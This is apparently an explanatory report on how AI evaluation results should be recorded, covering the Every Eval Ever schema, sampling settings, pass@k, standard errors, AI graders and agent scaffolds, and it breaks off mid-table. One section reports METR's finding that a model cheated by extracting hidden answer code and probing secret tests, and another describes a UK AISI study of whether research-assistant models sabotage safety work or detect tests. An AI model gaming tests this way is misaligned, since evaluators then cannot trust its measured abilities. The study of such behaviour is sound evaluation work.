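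Some of these differences are in what the formats record, not just where they record it. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread, while a standard error measures how precisely the average is known, so a program can't put the two in one column. The model path in an Inspect log can show that the model ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but the exact version, `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`, may appear only in the outputs for individual items. The harness records whether a higher score is better. Its converter takes the range of possible scores from a table of common metrics and leaves the range blank if the metric isn't there.

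### A schema for results from any source

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation methods, runs Every Eval Ever. The coalition's *Introducing Evaluation Cards* names Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI as the group's hosts. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* traces the Every Eval Ever schema to a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. The designers followed the example of Croissant, a metadata format for machine-learning datasets. About 40 researchers gave them structured feedback, and about 110 commented more informally.

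The schema included a field only if at least one framework or published result already reported it, most contributors thought people needed it to interpret or reuse a score, and others could be expected to report it in future. The designers left out everything else or moved it to an open field, `additional_details`.

The schema has five blocks of metadata, covering the source of the result, the model, the configuration, the scores and, optionally, the individual test items.

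### A record, line by line

Suppose a university tests another laboratory's small open model on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. A shortened record of the run, with invented names and scores, could look like this:

```
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "gsm8k/example-lab/model-7b/1780000000.0",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1780000000.0",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
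    "source_organization_name": "Example University",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "lm-evaluation-harness", "version": "0.4.9" },
  "model_info": {
    "id": "example-lab/model-7b",
    "inference_engine": { "name": "vllm", "version": "0.6.0" }
  },
  "evaluation_results": [ {
    "evaluation_name": "gsm8k",
    "source_data": { "source_type": "hf_dataset", "hf_repo": "openai/gsm8k" },
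    "metric_config": { "lower_is_better": false, "score_type": "continuous" },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.62,
      "uncertainty": { "standard_error": 0.013 }
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": { "temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 512 }
    }
  } ],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": { ... }
}
```

The first line gives the version of the schema, so that software can apply the right rules. The `evaluation_id` combines the benchmark, the model and the record's creation time, in seconds since 1970 (here 28 May 2026). If the university repeats the test at another temperature, only the time will distinguish the two identifiers. `retrieved_timestamp` repeats this time. An optional `evaluation_timestamp` gives the date of the test, which can be years earlier if the score comes from an old paper.

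In `source_metadata`, `evaluation_run` means the result comes directly from a run. The alternative, `documentation`, means someone took it from a paper or leaderboard. `first_party` means the evaluator is the model's developer, and `third_party` means the evaluator is independent of the developer. Batzner and colleagues also list `self`, for people who ran the evaluation and contributed the record themselves. The university in this example did both, so either `self` or `third_party` would be correct.

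The `eval_library` line gives the framework and its version. `model_info` identifies the model and how the evaluators accessed it. The university ran the model on its own machines with vLLM, an inference engine. If it had used a company's online service, the record would list an `inference_platform` instead.

`evaluation_results` has one entry for each metric. `source_data` identifies the dataset, and `lower_is_better` records whether lower scores are better, so software can rank them correctly. For example, a score of 0.31 is good for toxicity but poor for a programming test. `score_type` can also be binary or ordinal, so an evaluator can store ratings of low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, with a list of what the numbers mean.

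The generation settings apply to this metric. At temperature 0, the software picks the most probable token each time, and `max_tokens` stops an answer after 512 tokens. The last line, shortened here, points to a file of individual answers and includes the file's checksum and row count, so users can detect whether it has been changed or is incomplete.

The schema requires blocks for the source, framework, model and results. The university could leave out the generation settings, the inference engine or platform, the standard error and the individual answers and still have a valid record. It could also give the framework's name and version as "unknown".

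The file's name is a random identifier, so unlike a CMIP6 file name, it doesn't describe the contents. The folders are named after the benchmark, developer and model, and all other information is inside the file.

### One row for each test item

The companion file has a row for each test item. Each row must contain the prompt, the reference answer, the score, and an explanation of how the scorer found the answer in the model's output. For example, if the model wrote "She has 12 pens left", the row could show that the scorer extracted "12" and where it appeared. Without that explanation, someone who saw an answer marked wrong could not easily tell whether the model miscalculated or the scorer extracted the wrong number.

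Each row also has one of three interaction types. A `single_turn` row has one output, while `multi_turn` and `agentic` rows have a list of messages, which can include the agent's tool calls and their results. The schema doesn't allow a row to have both. Optional fields record token counts, response time and errors such as a refusal or timeout.

Two sources may number the same questions differently, so a row can include a hash, a short code that software computes from the prompt and reference answer. Identical questions get the same code. Batzner and colleagues used these codes to compare HELM's published results with their own repeat runs. On one benchmark, the official and repeat runs used different examples, so their results could not be matched.

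### Translating after the run

The three framework converters do some of what CMOR does. They put facts in their prescribed places, change names to a common form and, for the harness, turn "higher is better" into "lower is better". Contributors have also written converters for public leaderboards and other sources, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on software repairs.

CMOR, however, runs at the centre that made the simulation, where a programmer can answer questions about the data. It will not write a heat flux to a file until the programmer specifies the flux's direction. The Every Eval Ever converters start from a finished log or web page, and the person using them may not have been involved in the run. If a leaderboard gives a score but no sampling temperature, no converter can recover it. A user who knows the missing details can sometimes add them. For example, the harness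 converter accepts the name and version of the inference engine as an option.

The converters also infer some facts. The Inspect converter classifies a test as agentic if the log contains messages from tools. If a HELM log has no request times, the HELM converter uses the time of conversion as the date of the run, so the recorded date could be off by years.

Under one such rule, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer as incorrect when a row in the harness's sample file has no numeric score. A failure in the scoring software would then look like a mistake by the model and could affect its score. CMIP avoids this problem by using a special code for missing data, and Every Eval Ever's own policy for generation settings is to record that a value is absent instead of filling in a default.

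### Validation and corrections

Contributors can check a record on their own computers before they submit it. On submission, an automated check looks for missing required fields, wrong data types and values outside the permitted lists. The top level of a record may contain only fields that the schema defines. EvalEvalBot, a program on the repository, also checks that every file mentioned in a record is present and warns of likely duplicates. A maintainer then reviews the submission.

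Like CMOR's checks, these don't verify that a value is correct. A score of 0.62 in the right field passes even if the contributor copied it from the wrong row of a table.

Nobody may edit a record once the repository has accepted it, because earlier analyses might refer to it. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one gets a note pointing to its replacement. A retracted record stays in place with a flag and a reason. If two people disagree about a valid run, the maintainers can mark it as disputed, but they don't decide which result is right. Batzner and colleagues describe these procedures as a proposal, since no dispute had yet occurred.

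Maintainers decide on changes to the schema by consensus. If they can't reach one, they take a majority decision and record the dissenting views.

### Mostly papers and leaderboards

By 4 May 2026, the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues list 27 source organisations for its 229,572 results. About 71 per cent of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and 12 per cent from Hugging Face. Most of the rest come from leaderboards and testing companies such as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis.

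The large AI developers supply very little. Google DeepMind is the source of 108 results, ByteDance's Seed laboratory of 261 and Amazon Science of 16. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are not on the list, although the collection has thousands of results for OpenAI's models. (The list gives the source of each result, which may differ from the person who uploaded it.)

Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each format fills in a field and then averaged over the 31 formats:

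| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum number of tokens | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

This average gives every format equal weight, however few results it has. The platform is unreported or unknown in more than 98 per cent of all rows, and only about 2,400 rows identify it. The two figures differ because the largest sources rarely include the platform. For example, if one format had 160,000 rows without a platform and another had 100 rows that all included one, the average across formats would be 50 per cent, but the share of all rows with a platform would be under 0.1 per cent.

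IBM Research attributes the gaps to model providers, saying they named the platform 2 per cent of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25 per cent of the time. These figures don't quite measure what providers disclose, because most of the rows come from papers, often written by other people, and the temperature figure is an average over formats.

Some fields are blank because they don't apply. A local run has an engine instead of a platform, and temperature doesn't matter for a multiple-choice test that compares the model's probabilities directly. Other fields may be blank because a paper gave the setting in an appendix and nobody extracted it. The rates therefore measure what a user can find in the collection, which is less than what evaluators have published.

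The count of models is too high because the schema has a naming rule but no register of models like CMIP's. The list of the most tested models has 610 results for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and 604 for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Combined, they would put the model second, three results ahead of GPT-4, instead of seventh and eighth. "Gemini-2.5-Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro" are also separate entries. The sources include both "Allen Institute for AI" and "Ai2", which are the same organisation.

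### Accepting incomplete records

Batzner and colleagues accepted incomplete records because a stricter standard would have excluded most existing results. For example, requiring every record to name a platform would have excluded about 227,000 of the 229,572 records, apart from any local runs that could name an engine. Many of those results would be expensive to reproduce, and the missing settings may now be impossible to find.

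When records omit how results were produced, readers can't distinguish results from different procedures. A reader can make sense of the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B only because their records name the framework, which could have been given as "unknown" in both. Batzner and colleagues reply that analysts can filter out records that lack the facts they need. This works, but keeping only the records that name the platform leaves about 1 per cent of the collection.

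Leaving settings such as temperature optional is easier to defend for old results than for new ones. Someone copying a score from a 2023 paper often cannot find the temperature, but someone who has just run a test with Inspect AI already has it in the log. The `source_type` field distinguishes these cases, so the schema could require more settings for new runs while still accepting old scores. Climate science treats standard names similarly, since they are optional in CF but required by CMIP.

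Batzner and colleagues also acknowledge that the schema works best for text-based tests of one model and only partly covers images, audio, human preference votes and systems of several agents. They add that developers and leaderboard operators may continue to withhold settings, that analysts must find duplicate runs themselves, and that the schema can miss details specific to one evaluator's setup. Jan Batzner told IBM Research that reporting practices shift once a community sets a new standard, but the collection is too new to test this.

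### Open questions in version 0.2.2

Version 0.2.2 was still under review in July 2026, with 79 open comments and none resolved, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*. The comments were most often about the identifier for metrics.

One reviewer pointed out that the schema has no way to mark an average over several tests. HELM's "mean win rate", which summarises a set of benchmarks, has the same structure as a score on a single benchmark. Global MMLU Lite has a score for each language and another for all languages together, and software has to infer which is the combined score. A program that averaged every score in such a file would count some results twice.

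Others noted that contributors who had used their own code had filled in the framework name in many different ways. The reviewers leaned towards "unknown" over "custom", but had not decided whether "unknown" suited every type of field. The two words differ in meaning, since "custom" at least rules out the standard frameworks.

The field for the evaluator's relationship to the developer also lacked a clear definition. Sites such as LLM Stats collect scores from elsewhere. If a developer tests its own model and LLM Stats republishes the score, a contributor might enter `third_party` because the site is independent, even though the developer ran the test. A proposed fix would base the entry on who produced the score.

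Under a proposal for Drupal, a system for building websites, its evaluation records would use Every Eval Ever as the outer layer and keep Drupal's own details in `additional_details`. OpenEval has a separate JSON schema whose basic unit is the test item, and it reports more than 225,000 items and 8 million responses. Batzner and colleagues say they are working with two other projects that share evaluation results, so that Every Eval Ever can include those projects' data.

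### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the same coalition produced for reading the records. The tool combines Every Eval Ever records with descriptions of benchmarks and models from other sources. Its design draws on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

The tool first maps model names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to stable identifiers, so that their results don't end up in unconnected records. It then places each score in a hierarchy of benchmark family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a benchmark in the MATH family, in a collection by Artificial Analysis. The hierarchy separates averages from subscores, which version 0.2.2 of the schema does not.

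Each card has four signals. The first flags missing settings that a reader would need to reproduce the result, and the second measures how much of the expected documentation exists. The third shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and the fourth flags differences in setup and diverging scores. Researchers and policy readers get different views of the same evidence.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. The median benchmark had entries in only 10.7 per cent of its documentation fields. Where both a developer and an outsider reported on the same test, outsiders had filled in 16.6 per cent of the reproducibility fields and developers none. Part of that gap may come from how the results were collected, since a converter fills these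 fields from a framework's log but can't from a company's announcement.

Reports of the same test could rarely be compared on the cards, because 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the cards' 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. These cases may not be typical, since several organisations are most likely to test the same model when it is popular.

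### Scores on Hugging Face's model pages

Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026 to show scores where people choose models. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes how it works. A benchmark's page has a file that explains how to run the test, written in Inspect AI's format. A model's page has small files with its scores, which are also added to the benchmark's leaderboard. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and a badge shows whether the score came from the model's author, came from the community, or was independently verified.

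A score file must record only the dataset, the task and the value. It can also include a date, free-text notes and a link to the source. No required field shows whether the evaluator followed the benchmark's instructions, so a reader may see a score of 62 without learning the framework or temperature used. Model authors can also close proposals or hide results on their own model pages, which could make the visible scores more flattering than the full set.

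A converter now links the two systems. It copies the dataset, task, score and date from an Every Eval Ever record and adds a link to the full record, where a reader can look up any other settings. At first it handled only four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K. Before proposing a score, it checks the model's page and open proposals for an existing result on the same task. If it finds a different score, it reports a conflict and leaves the decision to a person.

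The scores are stored with the model, so the converter skips any model without a page on Hugging Face. This excludes many commercial models available only through a company's own service. The EvalEval Coalition gives organisations a "verified" checkmark if they submit results through their own Hugging Face accounts. The checkmark confirms where a number came from, but the organisation could still have made a mistake in the test.

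## What must a record say about sampling and scoring?

Every Eval Ever leaves sampling settings optional, so a valid record often isn't enough to work out what a score means. If a model attempts one programming task ten times and succeeds three times, its score can be 30, 71 or 0.8 per cent, depending on how the evaluator combines the attempts.

### Temperature and token limits

Temperature, T, adjusts a model's token probabilities before the software draws a token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to 1. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent and "no" 20 per cent, a temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, "yes" rises to 94 per cent, and at 2 it falls to 67 per cent. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the most probable token.

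Other settings narrow the choice further. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. With a top-p of 0.75 and a temperature of 1, the model above can only answer "yes", because the probability of "yes" alone exceeds 0.75. A reader who saw only the temperature in the record would expect the model to answer "no" a fifth of the time.

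If a model needs 600 tokens to solve an arithmetic problem and the token limit is 512, it never reaches the result and scores zero, even if its working was correct up to that point. A stop sequence, a string that ends the answer as soon as it appears, can have the same effect. Batzner and colleagues traced the empty Pythia answers in HELM's official records to a stop sequence. HELM limited answers to 20 tokens and ended them at the first line break. Every answer in the official run began with a line break, so HELM discarded the whole text and scored an empty answer.

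### Combining several attempts

Evaluators of programming tasks often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c = 3 of n = 10 attempts succeeded, they can estimate pass@3 as the fraction of possible groups of three attempts that contain a success. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(10, 3) = 120 groups. Seven attempts failed, so C(7, 3) = 35 groups contain only failures. The other 85 contain at least one success, though only one of them consists entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass@3 is 85/120, or about 0.71.

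| Rule | Formula | Result for n = 10, c = 3, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | c/n | 30% |
| At least one of k (pass@k) | 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) | 71% |
| All k | C(c, k)/C(n, k) | 0.8% |

An evaluator could also start from the 30 per cent success rate and calculate 1 − 0.7³ = 66 per cent for at least one success in three attempts and 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent for three successes. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@k and overestimates the chance of success on all k attempts, because the 30 per cent is an estimate. The record should therefore state the formula as well as k.

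The right rule depends on the use. A programmer who can test three proposed solutions and keep the one that works will care about pass@3. Someone who wants an agent to work unsupervised needs it to succeed every time. A third rule is majority vote, which takes the model's most frequent answer. Knowing that three of the ten attempts above were correct isn't enough to determine the result of a vote. The correct answer wins if the seven wrong answers are all different, but loses if they are all the same.

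The order of calculation matters too, as it does for `cell_methods` in CF. Two models can each succeed on half of their attempts across two tasks. One always solves the first task and never the second, so its pass@3 is 50 per cent. The other succeeds on five of ten attempts at each task, so its pass@3 is 92 per cent. The evaluator has to apply the formula to each task before averaging, which is impossible with only the overall rate. If the record has n and c for every task, readers can calculate any of these scores for any k up to n.

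The number of stored attempts should also match the settings. HELM's WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, requires five answers to each question and reports a score called `exact_match@5`. Batzner and colleagues found that the official records stored only one answer per question, and that `exact_match@5` equaled the single-answer score on every question. Their own runs stored all five answers.

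### Standard errors and repeated attempts

When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. It estimates how much the score would typically vary if the test used other questions of the same kind. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the score of 0.62 in the earlier invented record has a standard error of about 0.013. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, which here is from 0.59 to 0.65.

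The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated attempts at the same question are not. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, normally runs each of its software tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same 50 per cent chance of success, all six attempts would have the same result on only 3 per cent of tasks.

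A better formula is √((B + W/m)/n), where n is now the number of tasks and m the number of attempts at each. B is the variance of the success rates between tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p) within tasks. For a test of 100 tasks that follow GPT-5's pattern, with a 50 per cent chance of success on each of the mixed ones, B is 1/6 and W is 1/12:

| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each task | 5.0 points |
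| Six attempts at each task, grouped by task | 4.2 points |
| The same 600 attempts, treated as independent | 2.0 points |

The five extra attempts help little because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the test. Evaluators who want to know only how the model does on these 100 tasks, and not on similar ones, can leave out B, which lowers the standard error to 1.2 points. The standard error reported for the same 600 attempts could therefore be 1.2, 2.0 or 4.2 points depending on the method, so a record has to include the method.

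Comparing models also requires their individual answers. Suppose model A scores 62 per cent and model B 65 per cent on the same 1,000 questions. Calculated from the two scores alone, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. But the models may be both right or both wrong on 950 of the questions, with B alone right on 40 of the remaining 50 and A alone right on 10. The standard error is then 0.7 points, less than a quarter of the gap.

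### Different outputs from the same settings

Batzner and colleagues repeated HELM's published runs of three models on 14 benchmarks, and could match the questions in 39 of the 42 comparisons. On WikiFact, about 92 per cent of the scores agreed. WikiFact uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a run has a probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 4 per cent, that is 92 per cent, so chance alone could explain disagreement on this scale. (The comparison here is less tidy, since it sets one stored answer against five.)

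The Pythia runs used a temperature of 0, which should have removed the randomness, but the results still differed. HELM had sent the official requests to Together AI, a company that hosts models, while Batzner and colleagues ran the model with Hugging Face's software. The converted records showed the empty answers, but the team needed HELM's own files and source code to identify the host.

Rounding can also change an answer. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A host that processes several requests together may add the same numbers in a different order at busy times. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Fixing the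 seed, the number that starts the random number generator, doesn't prevent this.

Small disagreements remained in several of the other comparisons, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues suspected the serving software, but could not separate its effect from differences in numerical precision, the tokenizer or the copy of the model. Recording the host, the software version and the date would at least narrow down the possible causes.

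### Metrics that share a name

The two perplexities for Llama-2-7B, 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, come from the same total prediction error. Dividing the logarithm of the per-word figure by that of the per-token figure gives about 1.28 tokens per word. For OPT-6.7B, another Meta model, Batzner and colleagues report 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, or about 1.05 tokens per word. The conversion differs between models because each splits text into tokens in its own way.

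The choice of unit affects comparisons even when the label is correct. Llama's perplexity is 50 per cent lower than OPT's per token but only 28 per cent lower per word. Researchers who compress models use perplexity to measure how much accuracy a model has lost. The scripts for two compression methods, GPTQ and SpinQuant, report it per token, while the lm-evaluation-harness reports it per word and per byte. If someone tested a compressed Llama with the harness and took the original model's figure from a GPTQ paper, compression would appear to have badly damaged the model even if it had changed nothing.

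"Success rate" can be just as ambiguous. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of agents that operate a computer, a score that counts only fully completed tasks can't be compared with one that gives partial credit. An agent that completes three of ten tasks and earns half the credit on four others scores 30 per cent under the first rule and 50 under the second. A reader can calculate both figures from the credit for each task, but can't calculate either figure from the other.

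### Cheating, crashes and the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR first estimates how long experts take on each task, mostly by paying them to do it. It then fits a curve to the model's results, in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. A curve of this type has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

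In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better score. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests checked.

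METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model solved the task as set. But this can understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

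METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and its task set gives unreliable results above 16 hours. METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Someone who saw only "time horizon: 11.3 hours" in a database would have no reason to suspect any of this, so the record needs both the rule and the number of attempts it affected.

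Runs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30, and server crashes interrupt the other 10, its score is 60 per cent if the evaluator counts crashes as failures and 67 per cent if the evaluator leaves them out. Rerunning those 10 tasks could give any score from 60 to 70 per cent. Refusals and timeouts are harder to classify. A timeout may be a real failure on a task with a deadline, but a slow host could also cause it.

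Every Eval Ever can store such errors, and its converter for Inspect also keeps the reason each run stopped. Evaluators still have to report how they turned those errors into a score. Otherwise, a reader can see that ten runs crashed but can't tell whether the published average includes them.

### Which items the evaluator ran

Two runs of a benchmark can share its name, size and question numbers but use different questions. HELM's Entity-Matching test uses pairs of product listings from a dataset called Abt-Buy. When Batzner and colleagues repeated the official run, both runs had 1,000 examples with the same identifiers, but none of the prompts matched.

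HELM builds a table of candidate pairs, draws a random sample from it with a fixed seed and numbers the results by position. The row order changed between two versions of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, so the same seed selected different pairs but gave them the same numbers. A program that matched the runs by number would have calculated an agreement rate from 1,000 pairs of unrelated questions. Hashes of the prompts and reference answers showed that the pairs differed, and running HELM with the older version of pandas reproduced the official selection.

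A single hash can be too strict, because a small change in a prompt's wording gives the same question a new hash. The lm-evaluation-harness saves separate hashes for the original dataset entry, the prompt and the reference answer, so a reader can distinguish a reworded prompt from a corrected answer.

Benchmarks also change on purpose. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected version of the hardest tier has 43 problems, down from 50. A model that solved 20 problems in each version of that tier would score 40 per cent on the original and 47 per cent on the corrected one.

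One remedy is to rescore old models. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. It then estimated new horizons for 14 models on the revised tasks so that readers could compare them. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which changed the figures again. A record of a horizon therefore needs to give the versions of both the tasks and the analysis code.

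METR published a further update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour ceiling, but time horizons from before and after the change will need different labels.

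### Branching conversations

In some tests, it isn't obvious what counts as one item. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that work as research assistants would sabotage safety research. They built on Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the evaluator, plays the user and simulates tool results for the model under test. If the tested model refuses or says it may be in a test, the evaluator can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. One scenario can therefore produce several branches.

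Souly and colleagues calculate three figures for scenarios with several branches. If the model mentions being tested in only the first two of four branches, the result is 0 per cent when only the last branch counts, 100 per cent when any branch is enough, and 50 per cent as an average over branches.

They used the last branch to compare their scaffold with the original Petri, because they wanted to know how well each could produce a conversation in which the model didn't suspect a test. The last-branch figure would be a poor estimate of how often models suspect a test in general, since the evaluator often goes back because the model has said it suspects one. For sabotage, they reported whether a grader had flagged at least one branch. Readers can't interpret either figure without knowing the rule for scoring branches, and a record should also specify whether "samples" means scenarios or branches.

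### AI graders

Souly and colleagues used an AI model to grade the conversations for sabotage, with instructions describing good and poor work in each scenario. People reviewed a subset of the conversations it flagged, and every one they reviewed was a false alarm. The team based its results on the human review. The team also had little to tune the grader against, because it had no confirmed case of sabotage.

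False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. If a grader wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless conversations, a model that never sabotages anything will appear to do so 2 per cent of the time. Reviewing the flagged cases catches these errors but not the cases the grader missed. To estimate how many it missed, people also have to read a sample of the conversations it did not flag.

A change of grader can look like a change in the model. If the old grader marks 620 of 1,000 answers correct, and a new version accepts 590 of those and no others, the score falls from 62% to 59% although the answers are the same. Changing the grader's instructions can have a similar effect, for example if one prompt tells the grader to accept a correct result with faulty reasoning and another tells it not to.

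If people graded the work, the record should also include who they were and what instructions they had. In METR's November update, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. Other experts might have used a different standard.

### Fields for sampling and scoring

For a programming test with an AI grader, a record that covers these cases could contain the following, with invented names and values:

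```
"sampling": {
  "temperature": 0.8,  "top_p": 0.95,
  "max_tokens": 4096,  "stop": [],
  "attempts_per_item": 10
},
"metric": {
  "name": "pass@k",  "k": 3,
  "formula": "1 - C(n-c,k)/C(n,k), then mean over items",
  "credit": "full completion only"
},
"run_rules": {
  "crash": "repeat",    "timeout": "fail",
  "refusal": "fail",    "cheating": "fail",
  "broken_item": "exclude"
},
"items": {
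  "dataset": "example-tasks",  "version": "2.1",
  "in_set": 200,  "scored": 196,
  "attempts_marked_as_cheating": 31,
  "per_item_file": "items.jsonl"
},
"uncertainty": {
  "standard_error": 0.031,  "grouped_by": "item"
},
"grader": {
  "model": "example-lab/grader-2026-05-14",
  "prompt_file": "grader_prompt_v3.txt",
  "human_checked": { "flagged": 80, "passed": 120 }
},
"analysis_code_version": "1.4.2"
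```

The file of individual items would hold the hashes, the number of attempts and successes, and any errors. A test with branching conversations would also need a field showing which branches count.

Every Eval Ever has places for many of these facts, but Batzner and colleagues list no field for how an evaluator treats cheating. A contributor would probably have to put the rule in `additional_details`, where software can't reliably find it. The Inspect converter copies an AI grader's model name and prompt template into a block called `llm_scoring` if the log contains them. The record should name a dated version, such as `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`, because a provider can put a new model behind a general name like `gpt-4o-mini`.

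## What must a record say about elicitation and scaffolding?

A language model only produces text, so evaluators use software called a scaffold to let it browse the web or run programs. Changing the scaffold can change the score by more than the gap between two leading models. The scaffold is one part of elicitation, which also includes reasoning effort, budgets and the time evaluators spend adapting their setup to a model.

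### How a scaffold runs a model

Suppose an agent must count the pages in a company's annual report. The scaffold sends the model standing instructions (the system prompt), the question and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to search the web. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then outputs a request to download a file, and after that a request to run a short program that counts the pages. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, tokens or steps.

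Researchers call this loop ReAct, because the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Scaffolds vary it in many ways. A scaffold can give the model a whole web page or only an extract. When a conversation outgrows the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once, the scaffold can drop the oldest messages, replace them with a summary or end the run. It can also call the model in several roles, such as planner and checker.

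The word "harness" can mean either the scaffold or the evaluation framework that runs the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the scaffold from the framework, which it calls the "HAL harness". The HAL harness starts the runs, saves the logs and tracks the costs, and scaffolds plug into it through a small Python interface. A field called "harness" could therefore contain "HAL" in one record and "SWE-Agent", a scaffold for software repairs, in another, even if both runs used both programs. A standard needs separate fields for the scaffold and the framework, with a written definition of each. It also has to define "model", since Hardy and colleagues count GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort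 as two models.

The ambiguity can also hide why two scores differ. For example, a model might score 60 per cent on a benchmark with a scaffold that works the same way for every company's models, and 95 per cent with one that uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations.

If both records name only the evaluation framework under "harness", a reader could mistake the 35-point difference for progress between two versions of the model. Even if the records name the scaffolds, a reader can't tell from the two scores how much of the gap comes from managing the conversation, because the scaffolds may differ in other ways.

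### Three scaffolds on 139 questions

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared scaffolds directly. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used all 53 public questions at Level 1 and all 86 at Level 2, and left out the hardest level. Five models attempted each question three times with each of three scaffolds, for a planned total of 6,255 runs. Starace preregistered the hypotheses and kept reasoning mode off for every model.

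The baseline was the ReAct scaffold from a package of tests for Inspect AI. In the Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold, one model plays three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then follows it in a fresh conversation.

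These are the Level 2 scores in per cent, without the runs that hit a software defect. The last two columns give the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, calculated before rounding:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap with defective runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
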